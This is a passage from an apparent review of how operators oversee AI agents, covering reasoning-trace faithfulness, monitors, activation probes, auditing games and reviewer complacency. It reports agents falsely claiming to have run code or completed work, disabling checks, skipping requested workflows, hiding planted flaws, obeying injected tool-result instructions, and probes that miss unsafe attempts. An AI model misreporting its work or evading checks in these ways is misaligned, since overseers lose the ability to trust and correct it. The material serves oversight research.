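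Models trained for the task did much better, but mainly on texts that ended in a wrong answer. In those texts, 55% to 60% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, compared with 8% to 16% in texts that ended correctly. Part of the gap may arise because the consequential step in wrong answers was often easy to spot, since it stated the result with little prior support.

The study used models as readers, and the texts came mainly from a small model doing math. If the result holds for agents, software could help an engineer find where a failed run went wrong, but it wouldn't help much in explaining why a successful run succeeded. A reviewer who doesn't yet know whether the run succeeded wouldn't know how far to trust the steps the software picks out.

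Du and colleagues also used their measure to find reasoning text that had hardly any influence. They gave a model 100 stories whose authors, by common agreement, had behaved badly, and asked for a verdict. Without a hint, 58% of the reasoning texts contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the author had done nothing wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of the texts contained a consequential step. In most cases, the model was almost certain to give that verdict before it wrote any reasoning.

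### Asking the agent afterwards

An operator might ask the agent for its reason instead of searching the text. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this by planting a reason and checking whether models would report it. When asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, the models named Albert Einstein more than 99% of the time. The researchers then added a sentence to the reasoning text that told the model to leave Einstein out. The reason given in an extreme version was hatred of humans, and in a plausible version it was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. The model continued from the planted sentence as if the sentence were its own.

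The researchers did this with 50 such questions, running each one 100 times per model with each version. They also asked the models why they had left out the expected name.

| Model | Still named it, extreme hint | Still named it, plausible hint | Admitted the reason, extreme hint | Admitted the reason, plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
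| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted sentences clearly affected the answers, so reasoning text can affect a model's output. But the models usually gave a different, made-up explanation for their answers, such as wanting to include a variety of scientific fields.

Some of the admission rates are probably too low. Hao and colleagues write in one place that they asked the question only after an omission, and in another that they asked it in all 30,000 runs with a hint. If they asked it every time, DeepSeek-R1 was often asked to explain an omission it had not made. Its admission rate for plausible hints could then be as high as 63% among the runs where it left the name out (35.3 divided by 56.4). For extreme hints, the same correction gives only 7%. Training may also make models avoid repeating hateful statements, which would help explain why Qwen3-235B admitted plausible reasons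 much more often than extreme ones.

This finding undermines explanations that an agent gives after the fact, but not its original reasoning text, which stated the true reason plainly. If an interface lets the operator ask "why did you do this?", it should show, beside the new answer, the reasoning text from when the agent acted.

### False statements about the agent's own actions

Agents also misreport what they did. In an early case from April 2025, Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. When asked for a random prime number, for example, it described generating and testing one in Python. When questioned, it made up further details, including a laptop on which it had supposedly run a calculation. Transluce suggested that one cause was the removal of the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation,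 which might leave it with no record to consult when asked how it had reached an answer.

Agents with real tools still make such claims. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) compares agents to employees who hide bad news from a manager. When something in their environment blocked the task, agents concealed the failure and sometimes claimed to have completed operations they had not performed.

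Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of the problem in ordinary work, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done, and found 16,118. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported the state of its work. Typically it said that an upload, a test or a new feature had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. In more than a quarter of the false reports, the agent claimed to have met a condition the developer had set, despite visible evidence that it hadn't.

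Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often overall, but false reports made up a growing share of their objections. This increase is uncertain because it wasn't statistically significant in either code-editor or command-line sessions when the researchers analyzed them separately. False reports are more common on the command line, so part of the increase may reflect a shift toward command-line agents. The study also omits every false report that the developer believed.

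Transluce's judge for overselling doesn't depend on a complaint. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that the judge found overselling of any severity in 34.7% of the public SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own. The two groups differed in their users, tasks and models, so a team that wants to know its own rate has to measure it.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. Developers may be able to train agents this way, but an operator would still need to check a confession against the log.

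### What reasoning text is still good for

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) responds to studies of unfaithful reasoning by arguing that a monitor can catch misbehavior without a complete explanation of it. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, accepts that nobody should take everything in the text at face value. But its experiments suggest that the text might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

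METR compares reasoning text to a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks requiring memory or planning. The model can answer an easy question without the scratchpad, so it can write anything there. A complicated deception is harder to carry out without the scratchpad. Du and colleagues cite earlier work that supports this view, which found that reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task.

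Transluce's coding sessions include several revealing notes by agents. One agent acknowledged that the user had explicitly requested a workflow with required reviews, wrote that it was "tempted to skip the full ceremony", and then built the feature directly. Another considered fixing a set of errors but decided to switch off the check that reported them. The action log would show the disabled check, but the reasoning text also shows that the agent had considered the proper repair and chosen the shortcut.

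Suspicious text is therefore worth investigating, but clean text is a poor reason to approve a run. Suppose, in a made-up example, that 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty, and that the reasoning text reveals the problem in 20 of them but also looks suspicious in 10 of the 950 sound runs. Two-thirds of the runs with suspicious text would be faulty, but a reviewer who investigated only those would miss 30 of the 50 faulty runs. This imbalance is typical when many faults leave no sign in the text.

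| | Faulty runs | Sound runs | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious text | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Clean text | 30 | 940 | 3.1% |

Suspicious written reasoning raises the chance of a fault from 5% to 67%, but clean reasoning only lowers it to 3.1%. Training that rewards harmless-looking reasoning could make clean reasoning even less reassuring.

Evidence that a model's written reasoning is faithful isn't enough to show that someone can supervise the model by reading it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that readable and faithful reasoning helps only if a monitor can use it to detect dangerous behavior. A monitor may lack the expertise to do that. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a security test in which a panel of language models fell short even though it had seen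 the reference answer. The paper recommends that developers name the monitor they tested and the kind of failure they tested it on.

### How to display reasoning text

A display should label whether the agent or a summarizing model wrote each line. Levy, Du and Hao tested open models, whose original reasoning text anyone can read. The operator of a commercial agent often sees another model's summary of the agent's reasoning. If the summary omits a reason, the agent may never have written it or the summarizer may have dropped it, and the operator can't tell which without a label.

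The second improvement is to show the agent's claims beside the tool results. In the session where a broken question tool returned 16 empty answers, the agent invented its user's decisions. The reasoning text would not have exposed this, because it repeated the same false claims. After one empty result, the agent wrote that the user had selected "Keep both versions".

| Line in the trace | Who produced it | What it is evidence of |
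|---|---|---|
| An empty answer from the question tool | The harness | No decision reached the agent |
| The user selected "Keep both versions" | The agent, in its reasoning text | The agent proceeded as if the user had chosen |
| A "Decisions Captured" summary | The agent, in a message to the user | What the agent told the user |
| "No source for this decision" | A monitor, if the interface has one | A place for the operator to look |

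The operator can see the contradiction at once when the first two lines are side by side, as with the log and the cart in the pizza task. But no tool result can confirm that an agent chose one method over another for the reason it gave, so the display should label a line giving a motive "the agent's stated reason" and leave it unticked.

Readers of long reasoning texts also need suspect steps marked. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that splits a reasoning text into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier claims each sentence relies on. It checks factual claims against web search results. It translates logical steps into formulas and uses a solver, a program for checking logic, to test whether the conclusion follows. The display arranges the sentences along a line, marks errors in red and draws red arcs from each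 error to the later steps that rely on it. Clicking an error opens the evidence against it.

One participant used ReasonDiag to examine a wrong answer about a baseball player's 1977 season. The model had first given a statistic with the words "but I'm not sure". In later steps, it repeated the number as fact, though it had found no new evidence. Someone reading only the last few steps would have seen no sign of doubt. A display can prevent this by showing an "unsure" label on every later step that uses the number.

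ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors in 13 reasoning texts with 1,171 checkable sentences, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5, when simply asked to judge each sentence, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. Chen and colleagues accepted more false alarms because a user can check a short list of flags faster than a whole text. The tool flags claims when web sources conflict or are missing, and it flags any logical step that depends on an unstated assumption, so many flags will point to sentences that are merely incomplete.

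Sixteen participants rated ReasonDiag 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The study collected only ratings and comments and had no comparison group working from plain text, so it doesn't establish that people find more errors with the tool. Some participants struggled with the tangled lines that appeared when one step affected many others.

The arcs come from a language model's reading of the text, so they show which claims a conclusion appears to rest on. A reviewer needs this information to check whether the conclusion is justified. The arcs are easy to misread as a picture of the agent's decision process, but they don't show which sentences influenced the agent. Levy and colleagues' participants did little better than chance at judging that influence from the text.

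To show whether the written reasoning influenced the agent's action, an interface would need to run deletion or resampling tests on the model itself. At 50 continuations per step, a text of 300 steps would require 15,000 continuations. That is too many for routine review, but testing a few crucial steps might be worthwhile after a serious incident. These tests also require the original reasoning text and a model that can resume from the middle of it, so an operator who receives only a summary can't run them.

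## Can measurements from inside the model be shown to operators?

An agent's written reasoning can leave out the real reason for an action, so researchers also measure the computation that produced the action. They can already put these measurements on a screen, but the readings are often wrong, and even experts misinterpret such displays. For now, the measurements seem more useful for triggering an alarm that points the operator to the right place in the log.

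### Activations and probes

A language model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers, typically several thousand. Dozens of layers update these numbers in turn, and the model uses the last layer's output to choose the next token. The numbers at each layer are called activations. Their patterns are learned in training rather than designed, but they often correspond to something a person would recognize, such as which language the text is in or whether the model is about to refuse a request.

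A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations. Suppose the researcher wants to know when an agent is about to obey instructions hidden in a web page. They collect activations from many runs, label each run by whether the agent obeyed, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. A linear probe uses

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the text, w contains a weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function converts w·h + b into a score between 0 and 1.

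If a model had only two activations per token, training might give w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1. For h = (2, 1), the total is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so p is 0.73. For h = (1, 1), the total is −0.5 and p is 0.38. The calculation can finish before the agent acts, and it adds almost no compute because the model has already computed h.

Someone still has to choose the score that triggers the alarm. Suppose a probe scores ten steps of a run. The four harmful steps score 0.92, 0.71, 0.55 and 0.30, and the six harmless steps score 0.80, 0.45, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

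| Alarm above | Harmful steps missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.85 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 |

Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. To reduce both, the researcher needs a better probe.

### Why an accurate probe can make a poor alarm

Researchers usually summarize a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1 and a useless one 0.5. In the example, the harmful step scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.79. If the harmless step at 0.80 had scored 0.95, the AUROC would be only slightly lower, at 0.75, but an operator who could tolerate no false alarms would catch none of the harmful steps.

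*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found this problem in a small agent that had just read a tool result containing malicious instructions. The agent attempted each task ten times, and the probe predicted which attempts would carry out those instructions, with an AUROC of 0.922. Gao used separate tasks to set a threshold at which safe attempts would raise an alarm in at most 5% of tasks. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks that included an unsafe attempt. The result is not encouraging, but Gao had planned for at least 40 such tasks and therefore treats the test as too small to be conclusive.

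Repeated checks make the threshold harder to set. If each check has a false-alarm rate f and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% after ten checks and 64% after 20. Keeping that chance at 5% over a run with 100 checks would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per check. Neighboring steps often get similar scores, so the real chance may be lower, but a developer has to measure it on whole runs.

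That measurement needs enough safe runs. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent safe tasks. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of future safe tasks will exceed it, they need 0.95ᵐ to be at most 0.05, which takes at least 59 tasks. One of Gao's tests had only 23, too few to support even a 10% limit, so the system set no threshold. The future tasks must also resemble the old ones. In the test with malicious instructions, two thresholds intended to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0%.

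Probes did better on two simpler problems. With false alarms limited to 5%, monitors that combined activations with the visible text caught 64% of high-stakes requests and 72% of upcoming refusals. Gao also points out that activations are a fixed function of the text the model has processed. In principle, a perfect reader of that text could predict the agent's behavior at least as well as a probe. Probes are valuable in practice because real readers are slow and imperfect. A developer can test this advantage by comparing a probe with an ordinary text monitor.

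### Features and their labels

A probe tests for a property that someone chose in advance. To look for patterns nobody has thought of, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries, called features, in a large dictionary. Another language model usually writes a short label for each feature based on examples of text in which the feature is active.

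Anyone can browse such features on Neuronpedia, an open-source interpretability platform. A feature's page shows its label and the passages that activate it. Users can type new text to see whether it activates the feature, or steer the model by turning the feature up or down while the model generates text.

Feature labels can be wrong even when they sound right. One feature of Llama 3.1 8B on Neuronpedia has three labels, written by three different language models: "GUI", information about land use agreements, and occurrences of the word "steam". An operator who saw only one of these labels would have no reason to doubt it. Labels based on a feature's strongest examples can mislead because the feature may respond to something else in ordinary text. *Announcing Neuronpedia* gives this as the reason for letting users test features on their own text.

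Monitor, an interface from Transluce, shows users descriptions of the individual neurons (the units that make up a network's layers) that influenced an answer. Users can edit groups of these neurons to change the model's behavior. Steinhardt's *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* reports using Monitor to investigate why models often say that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. This suits a researcher who has time to study one puzzling answer, but an operator supervising hundreds of steps would have far too many neurons to inspect.

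### Describing activations in words

Newer methods describe activations in sentences instead of using a dictionary. An activation oracle is a copy of a model trained further to answer questions about activations. The user inserts the activations into the oracle's prompt and asks, for example, whether they represent the current task as a possible test. Training an oracle takes fairly little compute. According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), it took about a million examples and, for an 8-billion-parameter model, ten hours on one graphics processor or the equivalent.

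An activation oracle's answers are easy to read but hard to judge, because they come as plain text with no sign of certainty, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) observes. A negative answer is also weak evidence, because the activations may contain information that the oracle can't put into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) makes this distinction.

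A natural language autoencoder needs no question. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how one copy of a model turns a list of activations into a description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training reduces the average error

‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

where V writes the description and R rebuilds the activations. A good description should contain whatever R needs.

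*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applies the method to an agent that misreported a tool result. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions of Claude's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. A separate method, which traces how features affect the output, supported this account.

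However, descriptions often include invented details. In Anthropic's tests on Opus 4.6, claims about the general theme of a text were right 64% of the time, but claims about specific details only 24%, according to figures quoted in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise users to read for themes, give more weight to claims that recur across neighboring tokens, and confirm claims by other means. These checks apply to claims about the text, which anyone can verify, but nobody can directly check a claim about what the model was considering.

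Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions either. Training starts from another model's guesses about what the activations contain. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on a small model in which those guesses were deliberately false. After training, the descriptions still captured 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% after normal training, but only 0.7% of their claims were plausible, compared with 7.6%. Even the normal rate is far below Anthropic's results on a larger model, so the exact rates may not carry over.

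### Can auditors find a planted flaw?

Researchers test these tools with auditing games. They train a model to have a hidden flaw, then ask an auditor to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so most newer experiments use AI auditors.

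Anthropic reused the flawed model from that game, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training included documents about a fictional study in which the models used to grade AI answers shared certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. To win, the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find this common cause of the model's odd habits.

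Without access to the training data, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with activation descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions helped connect the habits to their common cause but didn't significantly increase the number of habits found. When the descriptions came from a later layer, they mentioned individual habits but never the cause.

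Sheshadri and colleagues ran a broader test on 56 models. They trained each model to have one of 14 flaws, such as flattering users or secretly favoring Russia's interests, and not to confess it. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses per investigation. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which didn't look inside the model, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many openings for the flawed model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

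Internal tools helped mainly on the easiest group of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the tools made the auditor slightly worse. The researchers also highlight a model biased against AI regulation, where the tools made a large difference.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the bias |
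|---|---|
| None | 1 of 16 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 8 of 16 |
| Activation oracle | 14 of 16 |
| Supplying the start of the model's answers | 15 of 16 |

Even here, the auditor did as well by having a second model write openings for the answers as it did by reading activations.

Some failures came from how the auditor used the evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one feature was about the input and output format of programming problems. This was a useful clue, but the auditor asked generic coding questions and never tested for cheating. A human operator could easily make the same mistake with a list of feature labels.

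Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the training that plants them can leave unusually clear traces. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behavior that nobody had planted. In one example, a model explaining a function called randomNum(max, min) gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors.

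An AI predictor read the conversation and estimated whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behavior. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoder features did not improve its predictions, and this held for predictors from three companies. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never connected the two. For edits that did change the behavior, the autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

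This result is especially credible because Karvonen, Ong and their coauthor Kantamneni had helped develop two of the three tools. It is also directly relevant to oversight, because an operator who asks why an agent did something wants to know what would have made it act differently.

### How people read these displays

People misread interpretability tools before language-model agents existed. In the 2020 study *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted people's incomes from census data, along with charts of how much each input, such as age or education, contributed to the predictions. The researchers had prepared six problems for participants to notice. For example, they replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, which produced a suspicious spike in the age chart.

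Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, but rated their understanding of the charts 5.6 out of 7. The 2.5 average overstates how well they did, because the questions about two of the problems pointed almost directly at them. For the other four problems, participants made 11 of 44 possible detections. One participant saw a spike at age 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Some trusted the software because it was popular.

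Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model than the other group, but they found the explanations about as reasonable and were about as willing to deploy the model. They were professionals reading charts of a model much simpler than any current agent.

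A more recent study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), shows that ordinary users can learn something from internal measurements. The researchers built a chat window for Llama 3.1 8B with a circular chart beside it that shows scores for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. They calculate each score from the activations just before the model replies. A second panel shows how a trait has changed over the conversation, and after each turn a notice such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" marks the largest change. Clicking on an earlier turn brings back its chart and the message that preceded the change.

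The 246 participants chatted for ten minutes and then rated the chatbot on the six traits. Some saw the full display, some saw a fixed chart from before the conversation, and the rest saw no scores. Ratings were closer to the model's internal scores with either display than without one, and closest with the full display. The effects were modest (d = −0.36 for either display against none, and −0.32 for the full display against the fixed one, where a negative number means less error). Only participants without a display became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot.

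The main weakness is that participants' answers were graded against the same scores that the display showed. One participant ignored the display, read the replies and called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic". This was counted as a large error because the internal empathy score had been negative on every turn. The scores did closely match the trait levels that the researchers requested in test prompts, but this doesn't establish that the score was right and the participant wrong in that conversation. The study shows that people can absorb the numbers on the display, but provides much less evidence that they judge the chatbot's behavior better.

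Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial in which people supervising agents used measurements from inside the model. Karny and colleagues suggest agent monitoring as future work.

### On the screen or behind an alarm?

The best argument for showing these measurements to operators is that they might reveal something missing from the log. An internal score could also make an operator less sure of a run that looks fine, as the display in the chatbot study may have done. That would help because the cleaner displays of finished runs made reviewers more confident in answers they wrongly accepted.

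But the operator would have to interpret one more source that can be wrong. A feature label or a fluent sentence about what the agent was "planning" looks like an explanation, and data scientists have accepted scrambled charts because they looked like explanations. Many operators also couldn't get the measurements, because computing them requires access to the model's activations. For commercial agents, usually only the company that runs the model has that access. Activation descriptions also take a lot of compute, since an autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for every list of activations. Anthropic considers it impractical to generate them for every token of a long transcript.

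The arithmetic case shows how to divide the work between operators and developers. An operator needs to know that the tool returned 492 and the agent reported 491, which comparing the log with the answer is enough to show. Finding out why the agent ignored the tool is the developer's job, since a developer can spend an hour on activation descriptions and confirm them with a second method.

Probes need little enough compute to run at every step, and a program can apply the threshold without anyone interpreting a score. Claude Code already has a probe that screens tool results. Like any other flag, a probe's alarm should link to the relevant place in the log, because an operator who saw only "deception: 0.83" would have to guess what the number means.

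The developer should set the threshold using whole runs of the kind of work the operator does, and check it again after every model update. Even then, most alarms may be false when harmful steps are rare. The interface shouldn't present a low score as a sign that it is safe to proceed, because in Gao's test with malicious instructions, every task with an unsafe attempt stayed below the threshold.

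## Why do people accept faulty work after checking it?

Most people who accept an agent's faulty work have checked it in some way. They run the supplied tests, ask the agent whether everything is right, or read the code and find it plausible. These checks often can't reveal the fault. Research on pilots, drivers and other people who supervise machines adds three older explanations: automation bias, complacency and the decline of vigilance.

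### Automation bias, complacency and vigilance

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) defines automation bias as the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too much and without justification. In a 2020 experiment, for example, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer (described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

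Complacency means monitoring a system too little, usually because it seldom fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interviewee who examined an AI's work closely at first, saw that it was good, and then decided, "I can offload this."

Vigilance, or sustained attention, declines during long, uneventful watching. In Anthropic's Claude Code experiment, for instance, the paid testers blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session than early on.

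A reviewer with automation bias adopts the agent's wrong answer after seeing it. A complacent reviewer doesn't look closely because past experience makes it seem unnecessary. Vigilance can fade even in someone who expects failures and is trying to watch for them. These causes often occur together. The testers, for example, may have grown tired and also learned that nearly every prompt was harmless. But the causes need different remedies. Hiding the agent's answer may prevent automation bias but won't keep a tired reviewer alert, and a break won't make a complacent reviewer check more closely after the system has worked 200 times in a row.

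### Bainbridge's irony and the Tempe crash

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Engineers automate the routine work and leave a person to step in when the automation fails, so the person gets the rarest and hardest cases. But doing the routine work had kept that person in practice and aware of what the system was doing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to agents. As an agent becomes able to do more alone, its operator becomes less prepared to step in when needed.

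A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how badly this arrangement can fail. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

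| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian but doesn't recognize her as one |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now see her |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent and holds back the brakes for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer away |

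Uber's engineers added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms and the operator could take control if the danger was real. The software therefore handed over a situation it could not handle, with about a second left. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, because she would have noticed the pedestrian without waiting for the software.

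The operator had been streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip and spent nearly a third of it looking down. The NTSB calls such prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency, and Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Research that the investigators cite found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. But watching a video, unlike drifting attention, breaks the rules of the job, so the crash is weak evidence of how a conscientious operator would have performed.

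The Uber crash is better evidence about the employer. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Five months before the crash, the company had also cut the crew from two operators to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and removed the colleague who might have seen the pedestrian or objected to the phone. When testing resumed, Uber restored the second operator, expanded training and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also left the car's factory-fitted emergency braking on, so that an operator's lapse would be less likely to kill someone.

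### Thirty-six programmers and 71 silent defects

Unlike the Tempe operator, someone who reviews finished code can take their time, and the code doesn't change while they think. Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people do under these easier conditions.

Thirty-six participants who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, which wrote one function per task. Two functions were correct, two had a silent defect but passed the supplied checks, and two visibly failed the checks and included a comment explaining the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The code had to pass the supplied checks before they could submit it, but the researchers warned them that those checks covered only basic functionality.

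| Function | Silent defect | Test that exposes it | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Merges back-to-back classes too | Two classes that share an exact boundary | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | Readings out of order | 4 of 12 |
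| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | The same tag in different cases | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect (4.12 on average in the first round) as when they resolved one (4.30), so reviewers' confidence would be a poor guide to which work to check again.

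Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones. The 16 participants who resolved one defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. Comparing ratings between people was much less informative because some people rate themselves highly whatever they do. Participants gave these ratings after each task, so some may have felt thorough because they had found something.

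Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of this gap must be time spent repairing and retesting the code, so it overstates how much longer the successful participants spent looking for the defect. More time also isn't enough on its own. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class-times task, longer than on four of the other five, but only one person in 12 resolved its defect.

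Careful checking was also hard to detect from outside. Participants were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they resolved the defect and 43% of the time on tasks where they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes might reward the wrong people. Smart glasses tracked eye movements and a watch measured heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished good checking from bad.

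### Where the checks broke down

To find out why people missed the defects, Dissanayake and colleagues categorized every message to the agent and every test that participants ran. They then traced how far each of the 71 attempts got.

| What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
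| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not manage to resolve it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

Two thirds of the misses (29 of 43) happened because the participant never tested a risk specific to the task. General checks included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to "check" its code. In the billing task, these checks and even a sensible test with a cancelled charge could pass while the function ignored every refund. To catch the error, a participant had to test a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, or spot the faulty line in the code.

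When participants saw evidence of a defect, they recognized the problem in 30 of 35 cases. They had more trouble thinking of a test that would expose it. One participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, tried mixed-case input and saw the function fail. Another ran the supplied checks, saw them pass and assumed that the solution was correct.

Programming skill helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Less experienced programmers were no less confident, even though they missed more defects.

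Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and their resolution rate rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do any extra checking in the second round (91%, compared with 92%), but they recognized 54% of the defects instead of 31%. Their average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. One participant reported feeling sure of all three solutions, then suspecting "a trap in the questions" after learning that one had failed. The study had no comparison group that didn't see results, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

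A visible failure seemed to have a briefer effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more attentive and a single success makes them less so.

That explanation fits the difference between the two groups but not the 9% figure. Participants who had not yet met a visible failure in that round resolved 39% of silent defects. If a failure sharpened attention only temporarily, performance should have fallen back to about 39%, not far below it. The 11 tasks came from only six people, who may have been weaker at finding these defects. The researchers adjusted for task difficulty and call the result suggestive.

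### Do agents erode the skills that checking needs?

If effective checking depends on domain skill, anything that weakens that skill will weaken oversight. Mitchell and colleagues summarize the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer," and argue that working with agents weakens domain skill.

They argue that to judge an agent's action, an overseer must know the task well, remember the agent's plan and earlier steps, and foresee what could go wrong. People acquire these abilities by doing the work, and an agent leaves them fewer chances to do it. As a result, they look for less evidence, weigh fewer alternatives and gradually get worse at noticing what looks abnormal. Newcomers may never learn to notice it. A more capable agent also fails less often, so people get little practice at catching failures, and those that remain take more expertise to catch.

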